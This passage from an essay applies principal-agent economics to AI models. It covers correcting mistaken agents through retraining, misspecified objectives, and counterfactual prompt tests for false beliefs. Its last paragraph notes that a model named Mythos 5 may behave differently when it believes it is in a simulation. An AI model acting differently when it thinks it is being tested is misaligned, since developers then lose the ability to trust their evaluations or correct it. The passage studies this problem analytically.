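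This makes a mistaken agent easier to correct. The paid agent in the two-action example needed a bonus of 200 because it doubted A. A developer can reward A without first convincing the agent, as long as the agent sometimes tries A during training. She can also stop the rewards once training ends, and the agent can't refuse the terms or leave for a better offer.

But retraining, like the altered rewards discussed earlier, may change an agent's behaviour without correcting its beliefs. A model trained to take A may have learned only to choose whatever is called A. LaCroix points out that developers program an AI system's objectives, whereas human agents already have their own. A conflict of objectives can therefore arise because the developer fails to specify what she wants, and she can make this mistake again each time she retrains the system.

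Economic models usually assume that the agent has one set of beliefs and acts on them. But Gemma2 often ignored its own correct calculation, and the AI models in *Semantic Bandits* chose differently when only the names changed. The earlier result that the loss can't exceed the agent's error about the actions' values relies on the agent taking the action it values most, so it doesn't apply to an agent like Gemma2.

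Unlike an employer, the developer can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point and change a single fact in the prompt. If supplying a true fact changes the model's choice, a false belief probably influenced the original choice. The test may mislead her if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5's reasoning suggests it might.
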